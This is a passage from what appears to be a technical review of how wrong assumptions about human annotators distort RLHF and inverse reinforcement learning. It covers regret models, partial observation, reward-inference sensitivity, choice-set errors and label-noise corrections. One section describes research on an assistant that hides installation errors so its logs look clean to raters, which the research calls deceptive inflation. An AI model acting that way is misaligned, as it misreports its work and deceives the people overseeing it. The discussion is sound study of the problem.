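Annotators with the correct belief did best in three of the four columns, but in the 10% column those who assumed a perfect agent did better. When the agent was clumsy, annotators who assumed it was perfect did only slightly worse than those with the correct belief (by 0.4 at a rate of 30% and 1.1 at 50%), while those who underestimated a perfect agent did worse by between 4.4 and 6.2. In this grid, at least, the standard regret assumption is a fairly safe default.

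To test whether real people's beliefs affect their choices, Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of a self-driving car driving well, another group a video of one crashing, and a control group no video. Everyone then compared clips of faster and more cautious driving, all of it legal. After filtering, 46 people remained in each group. Those who had seen the crash chose more cautiously than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crash would be more cautious than the other 31 percentage points more often than they would be less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

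This is decent evidence that such videos affect preferences, but weaker evidence that beliefs about the car explain the effect. A crash video could make people more cautious about driving in general. Participants described the car's abilities more negatively after seeing it crash, but that doesn't show their opinion of the car caused their choices. The analysis also used only answers given with extreme confidence, and the videos may have affected which answers people were that confident about.

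Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators representative clips of the current agent before they give preferences. This is easy to do and seems sensible, provided developers don't select flattering clips. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, address a related error in the algorithm. Datasets often mix clips from agents of different ability, but earlier regret-based methods treat every clip as if the best possible agent had made it. Their method records which agent made each clip and accounts for that agent's weaknesses, which improved results on simulated control tasks.

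### Seeing only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study an annotator who sees only part of what the system did. She uses what she sees to form a belief about what happened, then makes a Boltzmann-rational choice based on the reward she expects under that belief. A standard algorithm assumes she saw everything, so it learns how good each behaviour looks to her.

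The main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 3, a failure with a visible error is worth −1, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −2 because it is harder to fix. The log looks clean after a success or a hidden failure. If the annotator thinks 90% of clean logs mean success, she values a clean log at 2.5 (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 2). At β = 1, she chooses a hidden failure over a visible one 97% of the time. If she had seen what happened, she would have chosen it only 27% of the time.

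Her belief may even have been accurate when she started. But training on her choices makes hidden failures more common, so unless she notices, her 90% estimate becomes less and less accurate. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between appearance and reality would disappear if she knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly about the consequences, but they consider those conditions unrealistic.

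"When Your AIs Deceive You" defines two ways a system can fail. In deceptive inflation, it makes its results look better than they are, for example by hiding an error. In overjustification, it accepts worse results in order to make a good impression, for example by producing an overly long log. The paper proves that if the same events always produce the same observations, a system whose results look as good as possible but aren't must show at least one of these failures when compared with the truly best system.

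The algorithm could instead model what the annotator believes. This improved performance in the paper's small experiments, but it may leave the rewards ambiguous. In the example, an algorithm that accounts for the 90% belief can infer that a clean log looks worth 2.5. That fits a success worth 3 and a hidden failure worth −2, but it also fits both being worth 2.5. No number of comparisons between logs can show which is right. In other cases, the available observations do determine the rewards up to a constant.

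Lang and colleagues assume that the algorithm's designers know the annotator's belief exactly, which they rarely will. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) relaxes this assumption with belief model covering. Roughly, the designers use a model broad enough to include the annotator's actual way of forming beliefs, without having to know which one it is. The paper proposes a way to do this in practice, but its contribution is mainly theoretical.

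### Getting people to answer the assumed question

Developers can also try to change how people answer so that it fits the algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this with the delivery van task:

- They displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it. This works only as a demonstration, because it requires already knowing the reward function.
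- They trained people to calculate one of the two quantities and choose by it. In a follow-up, people trained on the van task and then judged clips from a different game.
- They changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

The table shows how often people chose the clip that the target quantity favoured, first in the control group and then with the intervention.

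| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displaying the values | about 40 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

The preferences of all four control groups matched regret better than partial return, which supports the 2022 finding but also left less room to move people towards regret. People who learned to calculate regret and then switched games reported more trouble concentrating than those who learned partial return, so fatigue may also have weakened the effect of the training.

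Displaying values and training people in partial return had large effects. The smaller effects are less certain than the reported significance tests imply, because the tests treat several hundred choices as independent when they came from about ten people. Filtering may also have made the training groups less comparable. For poor understanding or inattention, the researchers discarded 9 of the 19 people in each of the control and partial return groups, but only 1 of 11 in the regret group.

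Closer conformity to the human model usually led to better learned reward functions, but it doesn't help much if the goal can't be identified from choices that fit the model. People trained to use partial return did so, yet the algorithm that assumed partial return still learned poorly from their choices. The likely reason is the undetermined constant, since adding 50 artificial comparisons in which one clip reached the destination early improved the results.

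### Expression or preference?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward function. Their data mostly fit this description. After the training experiment, people rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average rating was 6.3 in the regret group and 4.2 in the partial return group. Many people in the partial return group were apparently following a rule they didn't fully endorse, which suggests that training changed their answers more than their views.

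But the experiments can't show that underlying preferences stayed the same, because participants used values the researchers gave them for each outcome, not preferences of their own. Someone judging advice about a family dispute is given no such values, and if Slovic is right that people construct preferences during questioning, a new question may change what they construct. Asking which answer shows better judgement could make an annotator care less about warmth, not just change how she reports her existing view. One test would be to ask the same people a neutral question some weeks later. If they returned to their earlier choices, the intervention had probably changed only their answers.

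### How much of this applies to language models

People usually compare two answers to the same prompt. In that case, partial return and regret predict the same choices if nothing important happens afterwards, because both answers start from the same position and V(start) cancels out.

Partial return and regret can also favour different responses in a conversation. Suppose one response guesses what the user meant, which gives a reward of 1 now and nothing later. The other asks a clarifying question, which gives 0 now but leads to an answer with a reward of 2. At β = 1, someone comparing partial return picks the guess 73% of the time, while someone comparing regret picks the question 73% of the time.

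Developers have often trained chat models to maximise the score of each response separately, ignoring later turns. Knox and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that this is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, but makes sense if annotators already took later turns into account. The scores are then advantages, and choosing the response with the highest one is correct. Adding them up over a long conversation or an agent's task would be riskier, because an arbitrary constant in the scores would encourage the system to prolong the interaction or cut it short. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that, to their knowledge, comparisons of multi-turn interactions were not yet widely used in training.

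Their interventions are also untested on language models. They expect people would find partial return difficult to apply to a model's answers. That leaves rewording the question as the most practical option, though it had the weakest effects on the van task.

Partial observation applies most directly to language models, since it can affect how people rate even a single answer. Lang and colleagues note that ChatGPT's users rate its answers without seeing the web pages it read. They also cite two 2024 studies as evidence that training on feedback from people with limited information or time can make language models deceptive. Showing annotators everything an agent did may not solve the problem, because a log can run to thousands of lines and an annotator who skims it still judges only part of what happened.

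## Inferring goals from behaviour with a wrong model of the person

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from what they do, so it depends on a model of how they plan. Suppose someone can take a reward of 6 now or wait one step for a reward of 10. She halves the value of a reward for each step she has to wait, so the later reward is worth only 5 to her now, and she takes the 6. An algorithm is given the immediate reward of 6 and has to infer the later one. It assumes a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that a reward one step later counts for 90% as much to her as the same reward now. If it also assumes that she always picks the better option, it infers that the later reward is below 6.7.

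A Boltzmann-rational version of the example shows how the error grows. At β = 1, she takes the 6 about 73% of the time, because it is worth 1 more to her than waiting. With enough data, the algorithm matches this rate by inferring a later reward of 5 divided by its assumed discount factor.

| Assumed discount factor | Inferred later reward |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 (correct) | 10 |
| 0.6 | 8.3 |
| 0.8 | 6.25 |
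| 0.9 | 5.6 |

The estimate gets worse gradually, but somewhere between 0.8 and 0.9 the algorithm starts to rank the later reward below the immediate one. If it could then give her either reward straight away, it would give her the smaller one. More data would reduce the uncertainty in the estimate without correcting the error.

### When a small error in the model stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model of human behaviour guarantees that the inferred reward function is nearly correct. They measured the model's error by KL divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as one becomes worse at predicting outcomes drawn from the other. They measured the reward function's error by the squared distance between its true and inferred parameters.

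They proved one discouraging theorem about tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any human model and any recorded behaviour, there is a hypothetical person who differs arbitrarily little from the model and whose most likely actions are exactly the recorded ones, yet the squared error in the algorithm's estimate of her reward is more than half the maximum.

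In the construction, the hypothetical person follows the human model except in a tiny interval around each recorded action, which she wildly overrates. For example, someone choosing a number between 0 and 1 picks 1. The algorithm infers that she likes high numbers, but she actually likes low ones and overrates a tiny interval around 1.

This requires a very unlikely coincidence. The divergence stays small only if the intervals are so narrow that she would rarely act inside any of them, yet every recorded action has to fall inside one. Hong and colleagues also think the scenario is unlikely in practice.

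Their other theorem is more hopeful:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · average KL divergence

The average is over the situations the person encounters. The theorem requires strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against a reward parameter, must bend downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount c. Such a curve has at most one peak, so once an action starts to become less likely as the parameter rises, it can't become more likely again.

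The condition can fail in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues give the example of a three-by-three grid where going up from the centre is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who goes up could therefore have a θ of 1 or of 9.

For a Boltzmann-rational choice between two options, the condition holds if the difference between the rewards is bounded, but c may be very small. At β = 1, the multiplier 2/c is about 19 if the rewards can differ by up to 2, and about 300 if they can differ by up to 5. Someone who nearly always picks the same option reveals little about how much better it is, so a small error in the model of the person can change the inferred reward a lot.

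Hong and colleagues require both the person and the model to meet the strong log-concavity condition, but with unlimited data, only the model needs to meet it. Moving from the true reward to the inferred one improves the model's average log-likelihood by at most the KL divergence. Strong log-concavity makes that improvement at least c/2 times the squared distance between the two rewards, so the squared distance is at most 2/c times the KL divergence. This is useful because designers can check the model they choose, but not the person.

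They also bound the divergence that particular biases cause. For someone who discounts at γ* when the algorithm assumes γ̃:

KL divergence ≤ 2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

With two actions, rewards of up to 10 and discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the bound is 320, while the actual divergence in the opening example is about 1.7. The bound guarantees that the error disappears as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one, but it can be much larger than the error itself. A similar bound applies to people with false beliefs about what their actions will do.

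To test the theorem linking small errors in the model of the person to small errors in the inferred goal, Hong and colleagues simulated people on three small grids. The simulated person could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or take a riskier route past lava to a goal worth 3, and 30% of moves went in the wrong direction. The algorithm had to infer the goal's value. Some simulated people underestimated how often moves went wrong, and others gave too little weight to later rewards. In every grid, small differences between the simulated person and the algorithm's model led to small errors in the inferred value.

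They also used Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, in which the algorithm had to infer the position of the landing pad. Ten people played, and the researchers trained a model to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the algorithm a near-optimal model of the player, the imitation model, and blends of the two. The algorithm inferred the position more accurately as the model it was given got closer to the imitation model.

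These results are encouraging, but each test had only one unknown number, which leaves few ways to explain the same behaviour. Blending in the imitation model also moves the human model straight towards the truth, while researchers who refine a human model in practice can't be sure their changes do the same.

### Which wrong models still recover the goal

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked how a model of human behaviour can be wrong and still lead to a reward function equivalent to the person's true one. They call a model robust to a given kind of behaviour if, whenever a person behaves that way, every reward function that explains her behaviour under the model is equivalent to her true one. The definition also requires that the person never behave in a way the model rules out, and that the model lead to an equivalent reward function when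 she behaves as it assumes.

They use two standards for whether two reward functions are equivalent. The weaker one requires the same behaviour to be best under both functions. The stricter one requires both functions to rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

They applied both standards to three human models. The first assumes that the person behaves optimally. The second, the Boltzmann-rational model, assumes that she values each action as if she will act perfectly afterwards. The third, maximum causal entropy, assumes that she maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping her actions random, and that she accounts for her own future randomness.

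| Human model | Errors that preserve the best behaviour | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

The Boltzmann-rational model is therefore the most robust of the three, but inferences that meet the weaker standard can still be seriously wrong. Suppose options A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and a biased person chooses them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. The algorithm correctly infers that A is best but ranks C above B, so if A became unavailable, it would choose C, the worst option for her.

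None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor, except in trivial tasks where actions don't affect what happens next. Suppose a person discounts at 0.89 and the algorithm assumes 0.9. She can walk straight to her destination or go via a café. A second person, who also discounts at 0.89, gets 890 more reward than she does for walking to the café and 1,000 less for walking on from it. These differences cancel (890 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 0), so both people behave identically, and the algorithm has to infer the same reward function for both.

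At a discount factor of 0.9, however, the same changes make the café route worth 10 less (890 − 0.9 × 1,000 = −10), and this may change which route is better. Larger changes that cancel in the same way can make the gap arbitrarily large, so no inferred reward function can be close to both people's. Evaluating everything at 0.89 instead doesn't help, because many reward functions explain the behaviour equally well at 0.9 but disagree at 0.89, and the algorithm may pick any of them.

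The same problem arises when the algorithm is wrong about the dynamics the person assumes, meaning what she believes her actions lead to. Suppose she believes she has a 10% chance of slipping on a path, and the algorithm assumes she believes it is 11%. Adding 900 to her reward for slipping and subtracting 100 from her reward for staying upright leaves her expected reward unchanged, so she behaves as before. At 11%, the same change would raise her expected reward by 10 (99 − 89).

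In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that with any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, none of the three models can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions. This distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all behaviour in the same order and 1 if they rank it in opposite orders, and most pairs are about 0.5 apart. In 2023 they had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would at least give a similar ranking of behaviour.

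They also considered people whose behaviour can differ from the model in any way, but only very slightly. In that case, no human model in which behaviour changes continuously with reward, including the Boltzmann-rational one, can guarantee a distance below 1. For example, someone with β = 1 who prefers A to B by 0.01 picks A 50.25% of the time, while someone who prefers B by 0.01 picks A 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point in predicting their choices is enough to reverse the inferred preference.

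### Why the two lines of work reach different conclusions

The disagreement is partly about which errors matter. The table compares the two distance measures for a choice between A and B, where the only parameter is how much better A is.

| True difference | Inferred difference | Squared distance | STARC distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.0004 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 81 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 4 | 1 |

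Skalse and Abate criticise squared distance because it can be tiny when two reward functions rank everything in opposite orders, and huge when they rank everything in the same order. This is a good objection, but STARC distance also has a drawback. It measures the possible loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst available behaviour, so it treats the first row as a complete failure even though the person loses only 0.01. For someone who is almost indifferent, squared distance seems closer to what matters.

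The more important difference is how many reward functions the algorithm considers. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate allow the reward to depend in any way on the situation, the action and what happens next, so changes to it can cancel out, as in the café example. In the opening example, the only unknown is the later reward, so nothing can cancel and the error grows gradually.

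Restricting the possible reward functions can therefore restore some robustness. Skalse and Abate point out that if only one step in a task carries a reward, a wrong discount factor no longer affects which behaviour is best. But a restriction helps only if the person's true reward function satisfies it. Designers who allow for only a few known features may get errors that grow gradually and still miss something the person cares about.

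Skalse and Abate's results also concern the worst case. A single pair of reward functions like the two café-goers' is enough to make a model fail their test, even if almost nobody has such rewards. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest limiting the analysis to likely reward functions, for instance simple ones. If the true reward function is simple and the algorithm favours simple explanations, it may never encounter such pairs.

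Hong and colleagues' guarantee depends on strong log-concavity, and nobody knows how often that condition holds. Skalse and Abate object that it is opaque and mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could make a catastrophic inference without knowing it.

The two sets of results are compatible. A wrong discount factor usually does gradual damage when the reward has few unknowns, but this can't be guaranteed for every possible reward function.

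People don't seem to have a single discount factor, so estimating it more accurately would not remove the problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites extensive evidence that people discount hyperbolically, meaning that value falls steeply over short delays and more slowly over long ones. Suppose a person values a reward t steps away at its size divided by 1 + t. She takes 6 now over 10 next step, because the 10 is worth 5 to her. But she prefers 10 in eleven steps (worth 0.83) to 6 in ten steps (worth 0.55). With a constant discount factor she would make the same choice both times, so no constant factor fits her behaviour.

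### When biased behaviour is more informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that biased people can be easier to learn from than perfectly rational ones if the algorithm knows the bias. They simulated biased people by changing one part at a time of the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the best achievable sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. The simulated people were noisy, short-sighted, over-optimistic, averse to losses, wrong about how much control they had, or concerned only with the most intense moment of an experience.

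These simulated people acted in 20 randomly generated tasks, each with 64 possible reward functions. The algorithm was given each person's exact bias and used Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for the reward functions. After 30 observed steps, every kind of bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the behaviour revealed more about the reward than optimal behaviour did.

A driving simulation shows how this happens. A car had to merge into traffic, and the algorithm had to infer which of four reward functions the driver had, some of which put more weight on speed. The table gives the geometric mean of the probabilities the algorithm assigned to the driver's true reward function.

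| Steps the driver planned ahead | Probability assigned to the true reward function |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way whatever their reward function, so the algorithm did no better than guessing. Those who planned three or five steps ahead drove worse, but their mistakes revealed what they wanted, because they overtook by going off the road if they cared enough about speed and merged otherwise.

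Random mistakes can be informative too. Someone who always picks the better of two options behaves identically whether it is better by 1 or by 2. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, so enough choices will distinguish the two. Chan and colleagues proved that there are tasks in which optimal behaviour reveals nothing about the reward and Boltzmann-rational behaviour identifies it completely. The inference works only if the algorithm has the correct β, because a stronger preference and greater care affect the person's choices in the same way.

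The benefit disappears if the algorithm assumes the wrong kind of bias. When Chan and colleagues' algorithm assumed that everyone was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its inferences about people with other biases were often worse than the probabilities it started with. Assuming the wrong bias affected the quality of the inferences much more than switching from one known bias to another did.

The opening example can produce the same result. Suppose the algorithm initially assigns equal probability to later rewards of 5 and 10. The person, whose later reward is 10, takes the immediate reward of 6. If the algorithm assumes β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, its probability for the true value falls from 50% to about 5%. With the correct discount factor of 0.5, it would fall only to 43%, and further choices would eventually push it towards 100%.

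Chan and colleagues found that a roughly correct model was often good enough. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength usually led to better inferences than assuming Boltzmann rationality. So did mistaking one form of short-sightedness (planning only a few steps ahead) for another (discounting the future too steeply), or the reverse. This fits Hong and colleagues' finding that inferences improve as the model does, though it also shows that the errors can be large when the model starts far from the truth.

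All of these people were simulated, and each had a single bias of a known form. Real people have several biases at once, and it is hard to learn both their biases and their goals from the same behaviour. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to be short-sighted when they demonstrate a task, so that robots can learn more from them, but they haven't tried it.

### Options the person never considered

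An algorithm can also be wrong about what a person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of someone buying peanuts. The shop sells an expensive packet with flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer one with more peanuts. She notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that thinks she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

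To see which mistakes do the most damage, they simulated people demonstrating routes across grids with patches of lava. Each simulated person chose the best route from a limited set, while the robot assumed a different set. The researchers measured how much less reward the robot earned than one given the true set. They ran 24 trials for each type of mistake.

| Routes the robot assumed | Best route open to the person? | Average loss |
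| --- | --- | --- |
| Only some of the person's routes | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's routes and some extra | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's routes and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's routes and some extra | No | 0.23 |
| Some of the person's routes and some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero for every type, so most mistakes didn't change what the robot did. The average in the last row is high because of a few trials with very large losses, one of which, at 24.7, accounts for half of it.

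Those disasters can happen when the person's choice is the worst of the options in the robot's model. In one example, she had only two routes, both long and full of lava, and chose the slightly better one. The robot's model left out the other route and included shorter ones with less lava that she didn't actually have. The robot therefore inferred that she wanted to spend as long as possible in the lava, when she wanted to spend as little time there as she could.

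The small negative loss in the second row means the mistake helped slightly. A single demonstration leaves even a correctly informed robot unsure of the reward, so a wrong assumption can, by luck, bring its estimate closer to the truth. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average loss is exactly zero if the person would choose the same route from either set and the two sets are equally likely to be swapped. Designers' mistakes are unlikely to be that symmetrical, so the theorem is little reassurance.

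Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options. If the robot's list includes everything the person considered, and she considered at least two things of different value, then the list contains something worse than her choice, and the robot learns at least partly in the right direction. The peanut robot also assumed too many options, but the shopper had noticed only one packet. Her purchase therefore carried no information about her preferences, and the robot inferred a preference only because its list included options she had not noticed.

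In a simulation of a more realistic mistake, a person thought that a demonstration had to end at the square called the goal, so she never considered a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. The robot treated that route as one she had rejected and learned a badly wrong reward function. Asking people which options they considered would help, although they may not know what they overlooked.

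### People who are still learning what they like

These analyses all assume that the person's way of choosing stays fixed, but people often choose differently as they gain experience. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before she finds she likes thrillers best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an algorithm can infer by watching someone like her choose, without seeing how much she enjoys each choice.

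One version of the model assumes only that the person is a no-regret learner, meaning that the average gap between her reward and the reward from the best choice shrinks to zero over time. The algorithm can then do nearly as well as she does by recommending whatever she chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total shortfall is at most 1 more than hers.

But the algorithm can't learn how much she likes anything else. A viewer who watches only thrillers may dislike every other genre or like them all equally, and she has no regret in either case. If thrillers became unavailable, the algorithm would have no basis for recommending something else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that for any algorithm, there is a no-regret learner whose rewards it never learns to estimate accurately.

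The other version assumes that she chooses Boltzmann-rationally according to her current estimate of each reward, and that her estimates become accurate over time. She then keeps choosing less-liked genres occasionally, and how often she chooses each one reveals how much she likes it. The algorithm counts all of her choices so far and applies the Boltzmann-rational formula in reverse:

estimated r(A) − r(B) = (1/β) · log(times she chose A / times she chose B)

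Suppose β = 1 and A is better by 2, but she picks between them at random for her first 100 choices, before she learns that A is better. The algorithm's typical estimate of the difference is 0.8 after 200 choices, 1.7 after 1,000 and 1.96 after 10,000. The estimate approaches 2 because her early random choices, though still in the data, make up a shrinking share of it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this works in general. If the total error in her estimates grows like the square root of the number of choices, the algorithm's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error shrinks towards zero. A similar result holds when her actions change her situation, with the errors weighted towards situations she visits often. The bounds become weak when she rarely chooses some options, because small probabilities are hard to estimate from a few choices.

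If the algorithm assumes the wrong β, the parameter for how reliably a viewer chooses what she prefers, it will misjudge the size of every difference in reward but still rank the genres correctly. Skalse and Abate found that the Boltzmann-rational model can tolerate this error. A false belief that she never corrects is more serious. If she wrongly thinks she dislikes documentaries, for example, the algorithm will learn her mistake as a preference.

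## How preference training copes with wrong labels

An algorithm that learns from comparisons also learns from the mistakes in them, and the damage depends on whether the mistakes are random or biased. Suppose annotators with β = 1 compare the same two answers, A and B, many times, and a Bradley–Terry fit estimates how much better A is.

In the first case, A is better by 1, and mouse slips reverse a random 10% of the labels. Annotators mean to choose A 73.1% of the time, so A wins 68.5% of the recorded comparisons (0.9 × 73.1% + 0.1 × 26.9%). The fitted difference is 0.78, which is too small but puts the answers in the right order.

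In the second case, A is better by 0.5, but B is longer, and annotators unknowingly give the longer answer a bonus of 1. They choose A 37.8% of the time instead of 62.2%, so the fitted difference is −0.5.

More comparisons make the right order more certain in the first case and the wrong order more certain in the second.

Random label flips shrink large reward differences more than small ones. At a flip rate of 10%, no answer can win more than 90% of its comparisons, so the fitted difference can't exceed 2.2. A true difference of 0.5 becomes 0.40, and a true difference of 5 becomes 2.1. A bias that adds 1 to an answer's reward does more harm when differences are small, because it reverses the order only if the worse answer gets the bonus and the true difference is below 1.

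### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu tested how reversed labels affect reward models, using Anthropic's HH dataset, which contains 160,800 training comparisons of answers for helpfulness or harmlessness. Before training, Wu reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random. The models were versions of DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma 2, with 2 billion. Wu then tested them on 8,552 other comparisons with their original human labels.

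The margin is the predicted reward of the answer people chose minus that of the one they rejected. Its average halved at a flip rate of 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the model scores the chosen answer higher, changed much less. The table gives DeBERTa's results.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy lost | Test pairs ranked differently from the model with no added flips |
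| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Accuracy holds up because random flips shrink differences without changing their sign. If a model's predictions matched the label frequencies exactly, its margins would halve at a flip rate of 25% when the true difference is tiny and 20% when it is 2. DeBERTa's margins halved at 16%, which is roughly in line with this. Gemma's halved at 33%, which is higher than an exact fit allows, so its margins must partly reflect something else, perhaps how far its training had progressed.

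Changes in ranking matter more than a smaller margin, which a developer can offset by raising λ. With 10% of the labels flipped, the model reorders 11% of the pairs, but its accuracy barely changes because its new mistakes and its corrections nearly cancel out. Some of this reordering is chance, because two models trained on identical labels with different random seeds would also disagree about some pairs.

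The flips also raised the correlation between length and predicted reward, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. Random label errors can therefore cause a systematic bias in the reward model, an effect the two-answer example can't show.

Wu also reversed 30% of the labels, chosen by margin. Reversing the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal and changed DeBERTa's ranking of 40% of the test pairs, while reversing those with the largest margins changed its ranking of 23%. The first result is worrying because people make most of their mistakes on close calls, though it is better evidence about bias than about carelessness. A careless person gets close calls wrong at most about half the time, and only a shared bias would reverse every one of them, as Wu did.

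To test whether reward models trained on flipped labels pick worse answers, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the one it rated highest. The picks of the model trained with no added flips scored 0.335 higher on average than a random choice. With 50% of labels flipped, the gain was zero. However, the scores also came from a learned reward model, the one trained with no added flips. It learned from the same annotators, so the test can't detect a bias they share or show what happens when training optimises for it. The human labels are an imperfect standard too, since the dataset's researchers agreed with its annotators only about 63% of the time.

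### Correcting for a known flip rate

Robust DPO, which Sayak Ray Chowdhury, Anush Kini and Nagarajan Natarajan proposed in 2024, assumes that chance reverses a known share c of the labels. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, give its loss for each comparison as:

corrected loss = [(1 − c) · loss(label as recorded) − c · loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2c)

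With c = 10%, each label for A counts as 1.125 labels for A and −0.125 labels for B, and each label for B counts the other way round. If A wins 68.5% of the recorded comparisons, its corrected share is 73.1% (0.685 × 1.125 − 0.315 × 0.125), and the fitted difference is 1, the correct value. Christiano and colleagues make a similar correction, with c = 5%, for contractors who sometimes answer at random.

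The developer has to know the flip rate, c. If the true rate is 10% and the developer assumes 20%, a true reward difference of 1 is fitted as 1.44. A more serious problem arises when each pair has only one label, as is common. The reversed label then has a negative weight in every pair, and a flexible enough model can lower its loss without limit by growing more confident in the labels it has seen. Developers would have to stop training early or limit the size of the rewards.

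The correction also makes a shared bias slightly worse. In the second case, it treats some correct labels as flipped and moves the fitted difference from −0.5 to −0.63.

Conservative DPO, an earlier method, trains the model toward a probability of 1 − c for each recorded choice, where ordinary DPO trains it toward 1. This prevents overconfidence but shrinks the differences further instead of restoring them.

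### Outlier terms for individual comparisons

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, don't assume a flip rate. Their method, R3M, gives each comparison its own outlier term δ, which can explain a label that the rewards make unlikely:

P(recorded choice) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δ)

The loss includes a penalty of κ · |δ|, with κ between 0 and 1, to keep most of the terms at zero. Training alternates between two steps:

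1. Hold the reward model fixed and set each δ to log(1/κ − 1) − (r(chosen) − r(rejected)), or to zero if that is negative.
2. Hold the outlier terms fixed and adjust the reward model to make the recorded choices more likely.

If κ = 0.5, δ is positive whenever the reward model favours the rejected answer, and is just large enough to raise the probability of the recorded choice to 50%. This limits the influence of any one label on the reward model. When the model scores the rejected answer 3 points above the chosen one, the label's influence is κ in R3M, compared with 0.95 out of a maximum of 1 in an ordinary fit.

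Bukharin and colleagues bound the squared error in the learned rewards by a constant times (s + m)/n, where n is the number of comparisons, s is the number of corrupted ones, and m is the number of prompt-and-answer combinations. With more data, the bound approaches zero only if the corrupted share does too. If 1% of labels are always bad, the bound levels off above zero. The theorem is useful only when few comparisons are corrupted, so it doesn't help with a length bias, which affects nearly all of them.

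The theorem also supports R3M less than it seems to. It sets the penalty at a level equivalent to κ = 1, where every outlier term is zero and R3M is identical to an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. It therefore shows that an ordinary fit can tolerate a small enough share of bad labels, but not that adding outlier terms helps.

*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) corrects a mistake in R3M's formula, which adds δ to whichever answer won, so the probabilities of the two outcomes don't add up to one. The paper also adds two penalties, one on answers unlike those in the data and one on length. Its guarantee again requires the total size of the errors to grow more slowly than the number of comparisons.

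The length penalty can undo a shared bias, but only because the developer identifies the bias in advance and guesses its size. In the second case, a penalty of 1 for B's extra length restores the true difference of 0.5, while a penalty of 2 makes it 1.5.

Chen and colleagues compared their models' answers with GPT-4's, adjusting for length. The full method won 7.6% of the time, compared with 7.0% for the outlier terms alone, 7.3% for the length penalty alone and 6.3% for ordinary DPO. These differences are too small to show clearly which part matters.

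### Ignoring labels that look wrong

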